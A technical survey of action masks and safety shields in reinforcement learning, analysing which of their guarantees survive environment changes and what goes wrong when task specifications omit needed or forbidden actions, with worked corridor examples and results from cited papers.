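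Beaudin and colleagues tested a mask on a real robot arm by placing an obstacle in its usual path. Without the mask, the arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs. With the mask, it never collided, although 25 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 11%. The success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took almost twice as long. In the failed runs, the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback controller kept pushing it back, so the arm stayed safe but never finished the task.

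In a further test, a person tried to steer the arm into obstacles by remote control, and the mask and fallback controller kept it away from them. The safeguard covered human commands because it sat between the operator and the motors. A static mask placed just before the actuators, instead of inside the policy, would also block excluded commands from operators and other programs.

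## Which guarantees survive a change of environment

Distribution shift covers several kinds of change. A robot may enter a new building, its wheels may wear smooth, its camera may fail, its owner may give it another job, or an update may renumber its commands. The table shows how each kind of change affects four safeguards. In the table, a state-dependent mask is one that follows a written rule.

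| What changes | Static mask | State-dependent mask | Predicted mask | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets new states | excludes the same actions | works if the rule covers the new states | may make more mistakes | works if the model includes the new states |
| Actions have new results | excludes the same actions, perhaps for an outdated reason | applies the same rule, perhaps with outdated thresholds | repeats what it learned under the old dynamics | fails if the model lacks a new result |
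| The agent misreads its observations | no effect | may apply the rule to the wrong facts | may make more mistakes | fails if the error exceeds the margin in the model |
| The task or starting state changes | may block a needed action | may block a needed action | may block a needed action | works if the agent starts where it can stay safe |
| A command triggers a different action | blocks the wrong action | blocks the wrong action | blocks the wrong action | fails, because the model is wrong |

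In every row, the static mask still excludes the same commands. Whether excluding them still does any good depends on what has changed.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

A shield stored as a table has no entries for states missing from its model. If someone opened a side passage in the corridor from the previous section, the mask for cells 0 to 5 would not cover the passage, and the program would need a default action there, such as stopping.

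A mask predictor always outputs a mask, which may be worse than failing visibly because the output may not show that the error rate has risen. In the earlier example, the predictor wrongly allowed descending on 1% of steps, and the chance of a forbidden descent within 100 steps was about 26%. If the error rate rises to 10% in unfamiliar surroundings, that chance becomes 95%.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) address this overconfidence in a simulated four-legged robot. They train several networks to predict whether the robot will stay up for a set number of steps, and give the most weight to the lowest predictions. For example, if five networks put the chance of staying up at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, the ordinary average is 0.79, but the average of the two lowest is 0.5. A filter then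 changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the predicted safety from falling too far.

As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a network trained on recent experience can lose the ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and keep replaying them. The robot fell less often when they added noise to its actions, pushed it or made the ground uneven. But the networks can all be wrong about the same unfamiliar situation, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. Predicting further ahead helped catch failures that develop slowly, but it made the networks harder to train and sometimes too cautious in new conditions.

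The drone test by Potteiger and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on a task-derived mask in a new environment. Agents trained in a grid world then flew in the AirSim drone simulator, where the one trained with masks did much better under random accidents. Potteiger and colleagues don't specify whether the masks stayed on in AirSim.

The change of environment was also fairly small. The grid was a map of the same simulated neighbourhood. The agent still opened boxes, picked up keys and unlocked doors in the grid world, because AirSim has no such actions, and the random accidents were part of the grid world as well. The test therefore shows how well the agents' navigation carried over to more realistic flight, but it isn't evidence about a mask's guarantee.

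### Changes to the recipes

A static mask does give one exact guarantee about changed dynamics. The probability of a particular run is

$$\Pr(s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots) = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi'(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state and $P$ the probability of each result of an action. If the mask excludes action $a$, then $\pi'(a \mid s)$ is zero in every state, so any run that contains $a$ has probability zero. It makes no difference what $a$ would have done. If an update changes only the results of excluded actions, a trained agent with the mask on will therefore succeed exactly as often as before.

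An experiment in the *SCALAR* paper shows roughly this effect without a mask. It changed one crafting recipe at a time in Craftax-Classic and measured how often agents collected a diamond. The ordinary agent in the table uses PPO. The last two columns show SCALAR, first with its old specification and then with the one the language model revised using new runs.

| Change | Ordinary agent | Old specification | Revised specification |
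|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Iron sword takes 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Crafting table takes 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

Increasing the materials needed to make a sword had no effect on SCALAR, whose agents almost never make one. The ordinary agent's success rate fell to 3.1%, probably because it made swords with scarce iron that it needed for a pickaxe. A mask that excluded sword-making would have protected any agent from this change, including one whose policy still favored making swords.

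In the other rows, where the task does need the recipe, small changes sharply reduced success. Requiring one more piece of iron cut SCALAR's success from 88.1% to 5.4%, because the planner kept sending the agent to make a pickaxe with too little iron. Requiring one more piece of wood for the crafting table, which comes early in the chain, stopped nearly every run.

A mask for the whole diamond task would not have prevented these failures. All four changes alter amounts, but backward reasoning uses only the kinds of things a task requires, so it would produce the same ten allowed actions before and after each change. The agent would still have failed for lack of iron, even with swords excluded. A separate mask for the pickaxe skill could have made matters worse. If it excluded "do" because the agent is assumed to arrive with all its materials, the agent couldn't mine the missing iron even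 when standing next to some.

SCALAR's experiment didn't change which kinds of items a recipe needs. Suppose an update made an iron sword an ingredient of the iron pickaxe. The mask would then exclude an essential action, and the agent would never succeed, however long it trained. An agent without the mask could still discover the new recipe by accident.

### A longer slide

For a shield, the most dangerous change is one that adds an outcome missing from its model. In the corridor with a cliff at cell 5, a step right could slide the agent one extra cell, so the mask allowed "right" at cells 0, 1 and 2. If the floor becomes slippery enough for the agent to slide two extra cells, a step right from cell 2 may end at cell 5, but the old mask still allows it.

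If the long slide happens 5% of the time, an agent that steps right from cell 2 on 20 occasions, walking back each time, goes over the cliff with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Before the change, this probability was provably zero under the shield. The mask recomputed with the new slide allows "right" only at cells 0 and 1, so the shield is easy to correct once someone knows about the slide.

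The guarantee would still have held if the one-cell slide had been more frequent, because the model already includes that slide. A static mask that excluded "right" everywhere would keep the guarantee intact for a slide of any length, but not if a strong wind could push the agent towards the cliff while the agent was stepping left.

A designer who expects the floor's slipperiness to vary can build the longest plausible slide into the model. The shield will then be needlessly strict on a dry floor, and its guarantee will still depend on the designer having guessed the worst case correctly.

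### Learning the limits from data

Data can replace some of this guesswork. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples of each action in each state to calculate a range for the probability of each result. Its shield then assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges.

It also keeps a budget $y$, the probability of a violation that it may still allow. When the agent takes action $a$, the shield assigns a new budget $v(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to

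$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v(s') \le y$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probabilities that fit the ranges, and $v(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ already violates the safety rule. This constraint keeps small risks from adding up, as they could under Könighofer and colleagues' probabilistic shields. With a budget of 10%, taking a 10% risk once requires $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,v \le 0.1$, so $v$ must be zero. The agent must choose the harmless action from then on, and the total risk stays at 10%.

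If the data only narrow the risk to between 5% and 15%, the shield has to use 15%. That exceeds the budget, so the shield allows the risky action only in a random choice that selects it with probability at most two thirds.

The proof holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. In the experiments, the ranges contained them with 95% confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions of each of three small environments, including a grid world and a form of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met their safety thresholds throughout, although each check used only 15 episodes per trained agent. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the thresholds when there were few samples. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the threshold.

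The guarantee holds under any change that keeps the probabilities within their estimated ranges, because the worst-case calculation lets them vary from step to step. But more data makes the ranges narrower. If the agent slid in 5 of 100 trials, the 95% range for a single probability runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If it slid in 1,000 of 20,000, the range is about 4.7% to 5.3%. Only the first range covers a later rise to 8%. The extra data allows a less restrictive shield for the original environment but leaves less room for change, so a designer who expects a change should widen the ranges.

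Data can't show that a result never happens, just as testing can't show that a mask predictor never makes mistakes. To rule out unseen results, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have to assume either that someone knows which results are possible or that every possible result has at least some minimum probability.

### Adapting while the agent runs

Instead of fixing the ranges in advance, a program can estimate the dynamics as it goes. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties vary between episodes. The program works as follows:

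1. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of outputs from a network trained in advance, and keeps adjusting the weights to fit the latest movements.
2. It uses its recent prediction errors to set a margin $\Gamma_t$, chosen so that about 98% of errors should be smaller.
3. It draws several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads.
4. It picks at random among the best of those that stay safe after it subtracts twice the margin.

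The program doubles the margin because its predictions of both the robot and its surroundings may be wrong. Suppose it predicts that the robot will end its next step 0.3 metres from an obstacle. If the margin is 0.1 metres, the action passes, because 0.3 − 0.2 leaves 0.1 metres to spare. If the robot drives onto ice and the margin grows to 0.2 metres, the same action fails, because the doubled margin is now 0.4 metres.

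This gives a much weaker guarantee than the corridor's. If a fraction $\delta$ of the errors exceed the margin, then in the long run the share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is small if the agent nearly always has a safe action to choose. In the best case, $\bar\epsilon = 0$ and the limit is $\delta$, or 2% in the experiments. That still permits 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. If the agent has no safe action, the program takes the one with the best score, and the limit can rise to 100%.

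Kwon and colleagues trained with gravity and four other properties set between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added extra obstacles. Their full method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky areas, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those received the true values of the hidden properties. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run. The method worked for values moderately outside its training range, but the bound assumes that the margin grows with the errors, whatever their cause. The team warn of "false confidence" when the earlier data barely cover extreme conditions.

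The margin grows only after the program has made bad predictions. The robots' properties stayed the same within each episode, so the experiments don't show what happens when a robot reaches ice at full speed.

### A backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy for the task and a backup policy purely for safety. It carries out the task policy's action only if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a low enough risk of an eventual violation. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The risk limits for each step add up to the total risk the designer accepts, so a total of 5% over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step.

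The method has three modes. The first requires the true probabilities and is safe from the start of training. The second estimates them from experience and gives a statistical guarantee. The third estimates the risk of each action without a model and guarantees that these estimates eventually become correct.

None of these modes helps with a sudden change that the agent has not yet experienced. In the corridor, the obvious backup policy is to keep stepping left. Under the old model, this policy can recover from anywhere that a step right from cell 2 might lead, so the program allows that step. After the floor changes, the same step may leave the agent unable to recover.

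Goodall and Belardinelli's second mode could learn about the long slide before the agent falls if the agent first slides from cell 0 or 1, where a long slide does no harm. But the program would have to apply what it learned there to cell 2. If it keeps separate estimates for each cell, it might get its first evidence about cell 2 only when the agent falls.

### Keeping several models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models instead of one. Each comes with a control rule and a computer-checked proof that the rule is safe if the model is right. At step $t$, the agent may take only actions that every remaining model $m$ counts as safe:

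$$A_t = \bigcap_{m \in M_t} \mathrm{safe}_m(s_t)$$

After each step, the program discards any model that the result contradicts. The agent provably stays safe if one of the original models is accurate and at every step at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. Results never contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every action the agent takes is safe under it.

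Suppose a step right always slides the agent the same number of extra cells, which may be one, two or three. At cell 0, "right" is safe under all three models, because even the longest slide ends at cell 4. At cell 1, the longest slide would reach the cliff, so the agent has to wait. One step right from cell 0 reveals the slide length. If the agent lands on cell 2, the program discards the two longer slides and can also allow "right" at cells 1 and 2.

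This works because the slide is always the same length. If the three models instead allowed slides of up to one, two and three cells respectively, a short slide would be consistent with all of them, so the program could never relax the mask.

In Fulton and Platzer's main experiment, a simulated car follows another, and an unknown factor, constant within each episode, multiplies its acceleration. The car had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 under their earlier method. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes that earlier method as using one monitor to check that actions are safe under the model and another to check that the real system still matches the model. The second monitor can detect a shift, but detecting it doesn't provide a safe action.

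The guarantee survives a change of any size if one of the candidate models describes the change and the program has not already discarded that model. If no candidate model describes it, even a small change can break the guarantee. Fulton and Platzer partly address the problem of discarded models in a version for tasks with several stages, which restores the full set of models at the start of each stage. An agent that works through a chain of skills could do the same.

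### Misread observations

When observations are wrong, a state-dependent mask can apply a correct rule to the wrong state. If the agent is at cell 3 of the original corridor and its sensor reports cell 2, the mask allows "right" and the agent may fall.

If the sensor's error has a known limit, the mask can exclude any action that is unsafe in at least one of the cells where the agent might be. The table shows the result for a sensor that reports a cell from 0 to 5.

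| Largest error | Readings at which the mask allows "right" |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 and 2 |
| one cell | 0 and 1 |
| two cells | 0 |
| three cells | none |

If the sensor can be off by up to three cells, even a reading of 0 could mean that the agent is at cell 3. The mask then excludes "right" everywhere, which makes it a static mask. As a designer allows for larger sensor errors, the mask rules out more of what the agent could do, until it becomes the static mask.

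A predicted mask usually has no known limit on its error. Tests can measure its average error rate under the test conditions, but calculations that treat errors as independent can be badly wrong, because a dirty lens may cause the same mistake on every step.

### Another task or starting point

An action that is irrelevant from one starting state can be essential from another, as with the light switch in Kumar and colleagues' playroom. A mask derived for the first state still excludes the action when the agent starts from the second, so the agent fails. For example, exploring the surface in Craftax doesn't require torches, so a mask for that skill excludes placing them. If a run began in the dark Gnomish Mines with that mask on, the agent could not light its way, even with torches in its inventory.

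A program can detect some of these cases before a run begins. Task scoping excludes extra actions because certain conditions are true at the start, and the program could save those conditions with the mask. If one is false at the start of a run, the program can compute a new mask or use the larger set of actions from plain backward reasoning, which doesn't depend on the starting state. This check takes almost no computation, but it covers only conditions in the specification.

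When the goal changes, the agent needs a new mask but can keep the same shield. The corridor's shield, for example, is valid whether the agent's goal is to reach cell 4 or to stay at cell 0. However, shields do depend on where the agent starts. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the backup policy is already safe enough in every starting state, and Fulton and Platzer's multi-stage version requires every state in which one stage can end to be a safe starting state for the next.

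### Commands that change their meaning

Every safeguard in the table fails under the last kind of shift. Suppose someone rewires the agent in the corridor so that "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. The shield still allows only "left" at cells 3 and 4, so an agent that reaches either cell must now go over the cliff. Without a mask, it could have chosen "right", which now leads away from the cliff.

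The static mask does even worse. Before the rewiring, it was the only mask that kept the agent safe on any floor, because it excluded "right" everywhere. After the rewiring, it still excludes "right" at every step, as intended, but "left", the only available command, now takes the agent off the cliff from any starting point.

In software, a simple precaution is to store the names of the excluded commands with the mask and refuse to run if the environment's list has changed. A robot needs a physical test, because a command's name doesn't determine which way the motor will turn. Suppose the normal and reversed wiring are two candidate models. The test can be run safely from cells 0 to 2, where both commands are safe under both models and a single step shows which model is right. At cells 3 and 4, the only command allowed under one model is forbidden under the other, so the agent has no acceptable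 choice.

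## What breaks when the specification is incomplete

If the specification omits a requirement, the mask excludes an action the agent needs, and if it omits a prohibition, the mask leaves a harmful action available.

The specification for the tea-making robot that had to leave the cat on its kettle was missing a requirement. A specification can also be missing a prohibition. Suppose the robot can fill the kettle from the tap or the fish tank. Both actions make "the kettle is full" true, so backward reasoning keeps both, and the robot may use water from the fish tank unless the specification forbids it.

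A designer can guard against missing requirements by listing everything that might matter, but a longer list also makes the mask more likely to allow something harmful, because extra requirements can only add to the actions that backward reasoning keeps. Missing prohibitions are also harder to notice than missing requirements. A tea-making robot that can't reach the kettle fails every time, whereas one that drains the fish tank can still make tea and receive the same reward as if it had done no damage.

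### The loss from excluding a needed action

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best average return the agent could achieve from state $s$ with every action available, and $V^*_m(s)$ the best it could achieve under the mask $m$. The loss from the mask is

$$L_m(s) = V^*(s) - V^*_m(s)$$

The loss in best achievable return from masking is never negative, because any policy that obeys the mask is also possible without it. The loss is zero if the agent can achieve the best return without using any of the excluded actions.

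Comparing agents trained with and without a mask doesn't measure this loss, because the mask also affects how well an agent learns. In the stock-ordering problem studied by Stappert and colleagues, when deliveries took a fixed time and a lost sale cost the same as storage, the agent without a mask had an average cost of 2.11, and the two masked agents had 2.19 and 2.20. When a lost sale cost four times as much, the masked agents did better, with 5.06 and 5.16 against 5.33. A mask can't improve the best possible policy, so the unmasked agent must have fallen short of it in the second case. The masks may still have excluded some of the best orders.

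The average loss from a missing action can look negligible when the action is rarely needed. Suppose an agent needs some emergency action in 1 of 200 episodes and loses 100 units of reward each time it is unavailable. The average loss is $100/200 = 0.5$ per episode. If conditions change and the agent needs the action in 1 of 10 episodes, the average loss rises to 10.

If the same mask also improves learning enough to raise the average return by 1, the masked agent's average return is 0.5 higher than the unmasked agent's in the original conditions and 9 lower in the new ones. The masked agent may look even better in testing, since a test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no emergency.

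### Bounds on the loss

According to Zabounidis and colleagues, existing methods for eliminating actions don't quantify the harm caused by errors in the mask. Two older papers offer relevant theoretical bounds, though neither is easy to use.

Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Improving Action Selection in MDP's via Knowledge Transfer*, bound the loss directly. Their agent first learns one task with every action available, then learns other tasks using only the actions that the best policy for the first task uses. This shorter list is a static mask derived from an earlier solution instead of a written specification.

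Their test environment is a grid where each move ends in one of five outcomes: the agent goes north, south, east or west, or stays put. For each state, one can list the best achievable values of the five states that might come next. If a state in the new task has nearly the same list as some state in the old task, the action that was best there is nearly the best here, and the mask allows it. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from a list in the new task to the most similar one in the old task, taken for the worst-matched state. (The two states must also be of the same type, such as empty ground.) Then

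$$V^*(s) - V^*_m(s) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is the greatest possible distance between two probability distributions, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ accounts for the same loss recurring at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, as in the experiments, the bound is about $27\Delta$. A mismatch of only 0.1 permits a loss of up to 2.7 in an environment where the best state is worth 10. The bound describes when a borrowed mask is safe, but it can't be used to check a mask in advance, because computing $\Delta$ requires the optimal values in the new task, which the agent is trying to learn.

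*What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed et al., 2020) starts from affordances, a psychologist's term for what an environment allows a creature to do. Each action has an intent, the result it is supposed to have in each state. For example, the intent of "left" might be that the agent moves one square left. The affordances are the pairs of states and actions in which the intent is achieved within some tolerance, so "left" in a square with a wall on its left isn't one of them. Affordances deliberately ignore the goal, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed.

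Their first theorem concerns an agent that plans as if every intent came true. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any intent and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, the plan falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.8, and the maximum possible return is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is also useless if any action fails completely in any state, as "left" does next to a wall, because $\epsilon$ covers every state-action pair.

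The second theorem is closer to masking, because the agent learns a model of the allowed pairs only and treats the others as impossible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plan falls short by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\epsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2NK/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the amount of data, $N$ is the number of allowed pairs, and $K$ is the number of policies that could be best among them. Allowing fewer actions shrinks the second term, because the agent has less to learn from the same data.

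Neither term accounts for a useful action that the mask excludes. The proof compares the agent's plan with the best policy in the model built from intents, and this comparison is valid only if the mask allows that policy's actions. Suppose a mask excludes an emergency stop whose effects the designer has described perfectly. The agent can't make the stop, but $\epsilon$ can still be zero, and the formula still approaches zero as data accumulate.

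In a 19 × 19 grid, Khetarpal and colleagues estimated a model from random walks of ten steps and varied how strict the affordances were. With 25 to 200 walks, moderately strict affordances gave the best plans. With more data, allowing more actions worked better. These were planning experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO, but they suggest that a mask with a few mistakes can help early in training and hurt later.

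### Evidence from incomplete specifications

Several experiments show what happens when a task description or a list of actions is incomplete. Only some of them used masks.

| Case | Missing item | Mask? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a plant in Craftax-Classic | sleep, food and water | no | 0% success, against about 91% with a corrected specification |
| Entering the dungeon in Craftax | fighting | no | 58% success, against 87% to 97% for most ordinary agents |
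| Moving a block to one of two targets | perhaps a better way to move it | yes, state-dependent | sometimes worse than without the mask |
| Crossing a grid after learning on another map | moves north and west | yes, static | worse than with all the actions |

The first two cases come from *SCALAR*. To eat a plant, the agent has to stay alive for the roughly 600 steps the plant takes to ripen. The game's manual doesn't explain this, so the language model left survival out of the specification. There was no mask, so the agents could have slept, eaten and drunk at any time, but none succeeded until the language model revised the specification using recorded runs.

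Ordinary PPO agents with the same kind of network and no specification ate the plant in 24% of episodes, and the best ordinary agent did so in 55%, so the incomplete specification was worse than none. Correcting it wasn't always enough. SCALAR's transformer version went through the same procedure and still scored 0%, and the SCALAR paper doesn't identify the cause.

A mask derived from the original specification would have excluded sleep, so no amount of training could have taught the agents to survive the wait by sleeping. The case shows that a language model can easily miss an essential requirement, but it doesn't measure the extra harm a mask would do.

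Fighting helps in the dungeon, but an agent can get there without killing any zombies or skeletons, so SCALAR's agents got little combat practice. Ordinary agents earned rewards for fighting and apparently used those skills to survive in the dungeon. Memory explains only part of the result, since SCALAR's transformer version succeeded 85% of the time, while the ordinary agent without memory succeeded 87% of the time. The combat explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by adding a combat skill and measuring the difference.

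A static mask would still have let the agent fight monsters, because attacking them uses the same "do" action as mining. But it could have excluded making swords, and fights would have been harder without them.

The block-moving case used masks, but Potteiger and colleagues' overlapping results don't show that the masks caused the difference. Their robot gripper has eight actions: moving in six directions, opening, and closing. The mask for handling the block can exclude some of the movements, which could prevent small corrections while grasping, though the paper doesn't establish which exclusions mattered.

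Sherstov and Stone's grid gives the clearest evidence that an incomplete list of actions can do harm. Their agent had 164 actions, each combining a direction with one of 41 speeds. Faster moves were more likely to succeed but carried a larger penalty and sometimes took the agent sideways. About 62% of the speeds were never worth using, so a good mask could remove many actions.

Masks derived from four training maps ranged from harmful to nearly ideal on the test map, depending on how well each training map represented it. On one training map, the best policy moved only south and east. An agent restricted to those actions did worse on the test map than one with all 164 actions, and the difference was statistically significant over 100 runs. The mask from a second map left out slow moves south and east. It eventually beat the full list but fell well short of the best mask. The other two maps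 required much the same actions as the test map, and their masks did about as well as a perfect one.

### Learning from successful runs

SCALAR looks for errors in a specification by recording successful runs and giving them to the language model. Each record contains the facts at every step of the skill, from start to end. The middle steps matter because an agent may make up for a missing requirement along the way. In the paper's example, an iron pickaxe needs three pieces of iron, but the plan supplies only two. Occasionally the agent finds more iron nearby, picks it up and succeeds. The starting state alone would suggest that two pieces are enough, but the full record shows the agent collecting a third.

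If the language model changes the specification, SCALAR discards the partly trained policy and starts again. This happened three times in the diamond task, each time to correct the amounts of wood, stone or iron. SCALAR calls it an open problem to correct mistakes about which kinds of things a task requires in domains where the language model's expectations are systematically wrong. Those are the important mistakes for a mask, because the amounts don't affect it.

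SCALAR normally examines ten successful runs. If the agent needs an action in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that it never needs that action in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$.

| How often the agent needs the action | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 200 | 95% | 598 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 29,956 |

The last column is approximately $3/p$. In Craftax, 600 runs of 1,500 steps take a few seconds to simulate. These runs are far too much for a language model to read comfortably, but a program could pick out the ones in which the agent used an action the mask would exclude.

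Looking only at successful runs makes rare emergencies even harder to find. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of ordinary episodes but in only 10% of those with an emergency. If emergencies occur in 1 of 200 episodes, they make up about 1 in 1,800 successful ones, and it would take about 5,400 successful runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An emergency that the agent never survives would not appear at all. SCALAR examines failed runs only when a skill hardly ever succeeds, which would not be the case in this example.

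Collecting more runs under the mask won't show which useful action the specification left out. Because the mask gives an excluded action zero probability, the agent never tries it, and every successful run seems to confirm that the agent doesn't need it. Failed runs may contain clues, such as the agent dying of exhaustion, but someone still has to guess which action would have helped.

Runs used to check a mask must come from agents without it, because a masked agent never takes the actions the mask blocks. The guarantee therefore can't cover an agent while it collects those runs. Any action restored after the check is also permanently excluded from the guarantee.

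Even a run without the mask doesn't show whether the agent needed the actions it took, because policies also take useless ones, as SCALAR's agents did with torches. A program that can save and restore the game could test this by returning to the moment before the agent slept, for example, and continuing 100 times with sleep allowed and 100 times with it masked. If masking sleep cut the success rate from 90% to 20%, sleep probably mattered. The test could overstate the need for sleep, because a policy that has learned to rely on it may fail without it even if another policy could succeed.

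### Asking an expert

Expert demonstrations can show which actions are needed without letting the agent take them, so the agent's mask can stay on while someone collects the demonstrations. Potteiger and colleagues propose using ten demonstrations to test a language model's formulas when no environment model is available for a solver.

An expert's habits can make demonstrations misleading. In an example from Potteiger and colleagues, an expert in the LockedRoom task might always drop the key after opening the door. Dropping the key undoes the subtask of picking it up, so every demonstration would fail the check that looks for runs in which completed subtasks stay complete, even though an agent could keep holding the key. Potteiger and colleagues recommend using several experts with different strategies, and note that demonstrations don't give the formal guarantees a solver can.

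Ten expert demonstrations are no more likely than ten other runs to reveal an action that is needed in only 1 of 200 episodes. They may be less likely to, because skilled people tend to avoid the situations that require emergency actions. A good driver's recordings, for example, contain few skids. Asking the expert to start in a skid and recover would be more useful, as would asking which actions they would always want available.

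### Varying the task

Sherstov and Stone repair their lists by inventing other tasks in the same environment:

1. Choose about 10% of the states at random, and give each a random fixed value between the lowest and highest possible.
2. Learn the best policy for this artificial task, using the experience already collected for the original one.
3. Add the actions this policy uses to the list.
4. Repeat with new random values, ten times in the experiments.

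The agent can then still learn to move north and west from a map with its goal in the southeast, because some of the high random values lie in those directions. The method needs more computation but no further experience. On all four training maps, including the misleading one, the expanded list did about as well as a list of exactly the right actions, and better than the full list of 164 actions.

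Part of that advantage may come from how the agents explored. When the agents with reduced lists tried actions at random, they favoured those that had been best in many states of the earlier task, whereas the agent with the full list tried all actions equally. The comparison therefore combines the effect of removing actions with the effect of choosing better among the rest.

This repair allows too many actions when a mask is supposed to guarantee something. If a state in which a Craftax agent owned a sword were randomly assigned a high value, the best policy for that artificial task would make one, and sword-making would return to the list of allowed actions. The final mask would exclude only actions that are useless for nearly any goal, so it would no longer be specific to the task it was derived from. The method also learns from old experience, so it can't identify an action that becomes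 useful only when the environment changes.

A designer could avoid the first problem by varying the task only in ways that might occur in practice. A delivery robot, for instance, could train with other destinations, blocked corridors and a low battery. The mask would then allow only what those tasks require, but someone has to think of the variations.

### Trial runs without the mask

Another way to look for a missing action is to train one agent with the mask and one without, then compare their returns. Switching off the mask for an agent trained with it isn't a good test, because that agent has never learned to use the excluded actions.

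Comparing average returns is a poor way to detect that a mask blocks an action the agent rarely needs. If returns have a standard deviation of about 10 across episodes and the mask lowers the average by 0.5, an experiment needs about 6,300 episodes from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need many agents trained with the mask and many without, because differences between training runs can easily be larger than 0.5. If the mask also improves learning, that gain could hide the loss completely.

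Starting some episodes in the emergency is much more efficient. If the designer knows that the robot may catch fire, a few dozen trials that begin with a fire would show whether the masked agent can cope, without waiting for the 1 episode in 200 in which a fire occurs. This works only for emergencies that someone has imagined, so ordinary unmasked runs are still useful for finding others.

Unmasked trials in a simulator do not weaken the guarantee, because the mask can stay on whenever the agent acts in the real world. On a real machine, each unmasked trial suspends the guarantee and lets the agent take the actions the mask was meant to prevent.

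### Soft masks

A soft mask only subtracts a penalty from an action's score. If the action turns out to be valuable in some state, training can raise its score there enough to overcome the penalty. This lets the agent correct a mistake in the specification, but it also means the mask can't guarantee that the agent avoids a forbidden action, because training can change the action's probability.

The size of the penalty determines how quickly the agent can discover the mistake. Suppose there are ten allowed actions with equal scores, plus an emergency action that would have the same score without the penalty. An emergency occurs in 1 of 200 episodes and gives the agent 20 steps to respond.

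| Penalty on the score | Emergencies in which an untrained agent tries the action | Episodes until this first happens, on average | Ordinary 1,000-step episodes with at least one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | about 2,100 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.18% | about 110,000 | 9% |

With the smaller penalty, the agent soon learns that the action is useful, but it also takes it in almost every ordinary episode. With the larger penalty, the agent takes the action less often in ordinary episodes but needs longer to learn that it is useful. A simulator as fast as Craftax can run 110,000 such episodes in under ten minutes. Because a physical robot can't run episodes that fast, a strong soft mask on a robot may be nearly as hard to correct as a hard one.

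Sherstov and Stone's exploration method is less strict than a mask. The agent keeps every action, but when it explores, it picks each one with probability proportional to how often that action was best in the earlier task. An action that was never best would have no chance of being picked this way, so every action should get a small minimum probability. This approach helps learning but gives up the mask's guarantee entirely.

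When actions have a natural ranking, as quantities do, one compromise is to loosen the mask. In the stock-ordering problem, one mask allowed any order within 10 units of the amount given by a standard rule. A designer who suspects that the rule is unreliable can widen the range to 20 or 30 units, which still guarantees that the agent won't order an absurd amount.

### Reserving emergency actions

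Instead of softening the whole mask, a designer can keep a short list of actions that no mask may exclude, such as stopping, sleeping or calling for help. If $R$ is this list, the agent may take action $a$ whenever

$$m(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{or} \quad a \in R$$

The guarantee still holds exactly for every action except the reserved ones, which should therefore be actions that do little harm when the agent takes them needlessly. Stopping is usually a good choice for a delivery robot but a bad one for an aircraft.

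When a reserved action is risky, the mask can block it unless some condition holds. A Craftax agent might be allowed to sleep only when its energy is below 3. The guarantee is then that the agent never sleeps unless the labelling function labels its energy as low, so the guarantee depends on that function. If the function recognises 90% of emergencies and the agent responds correctly to all of them, the average loss in the earlier example falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

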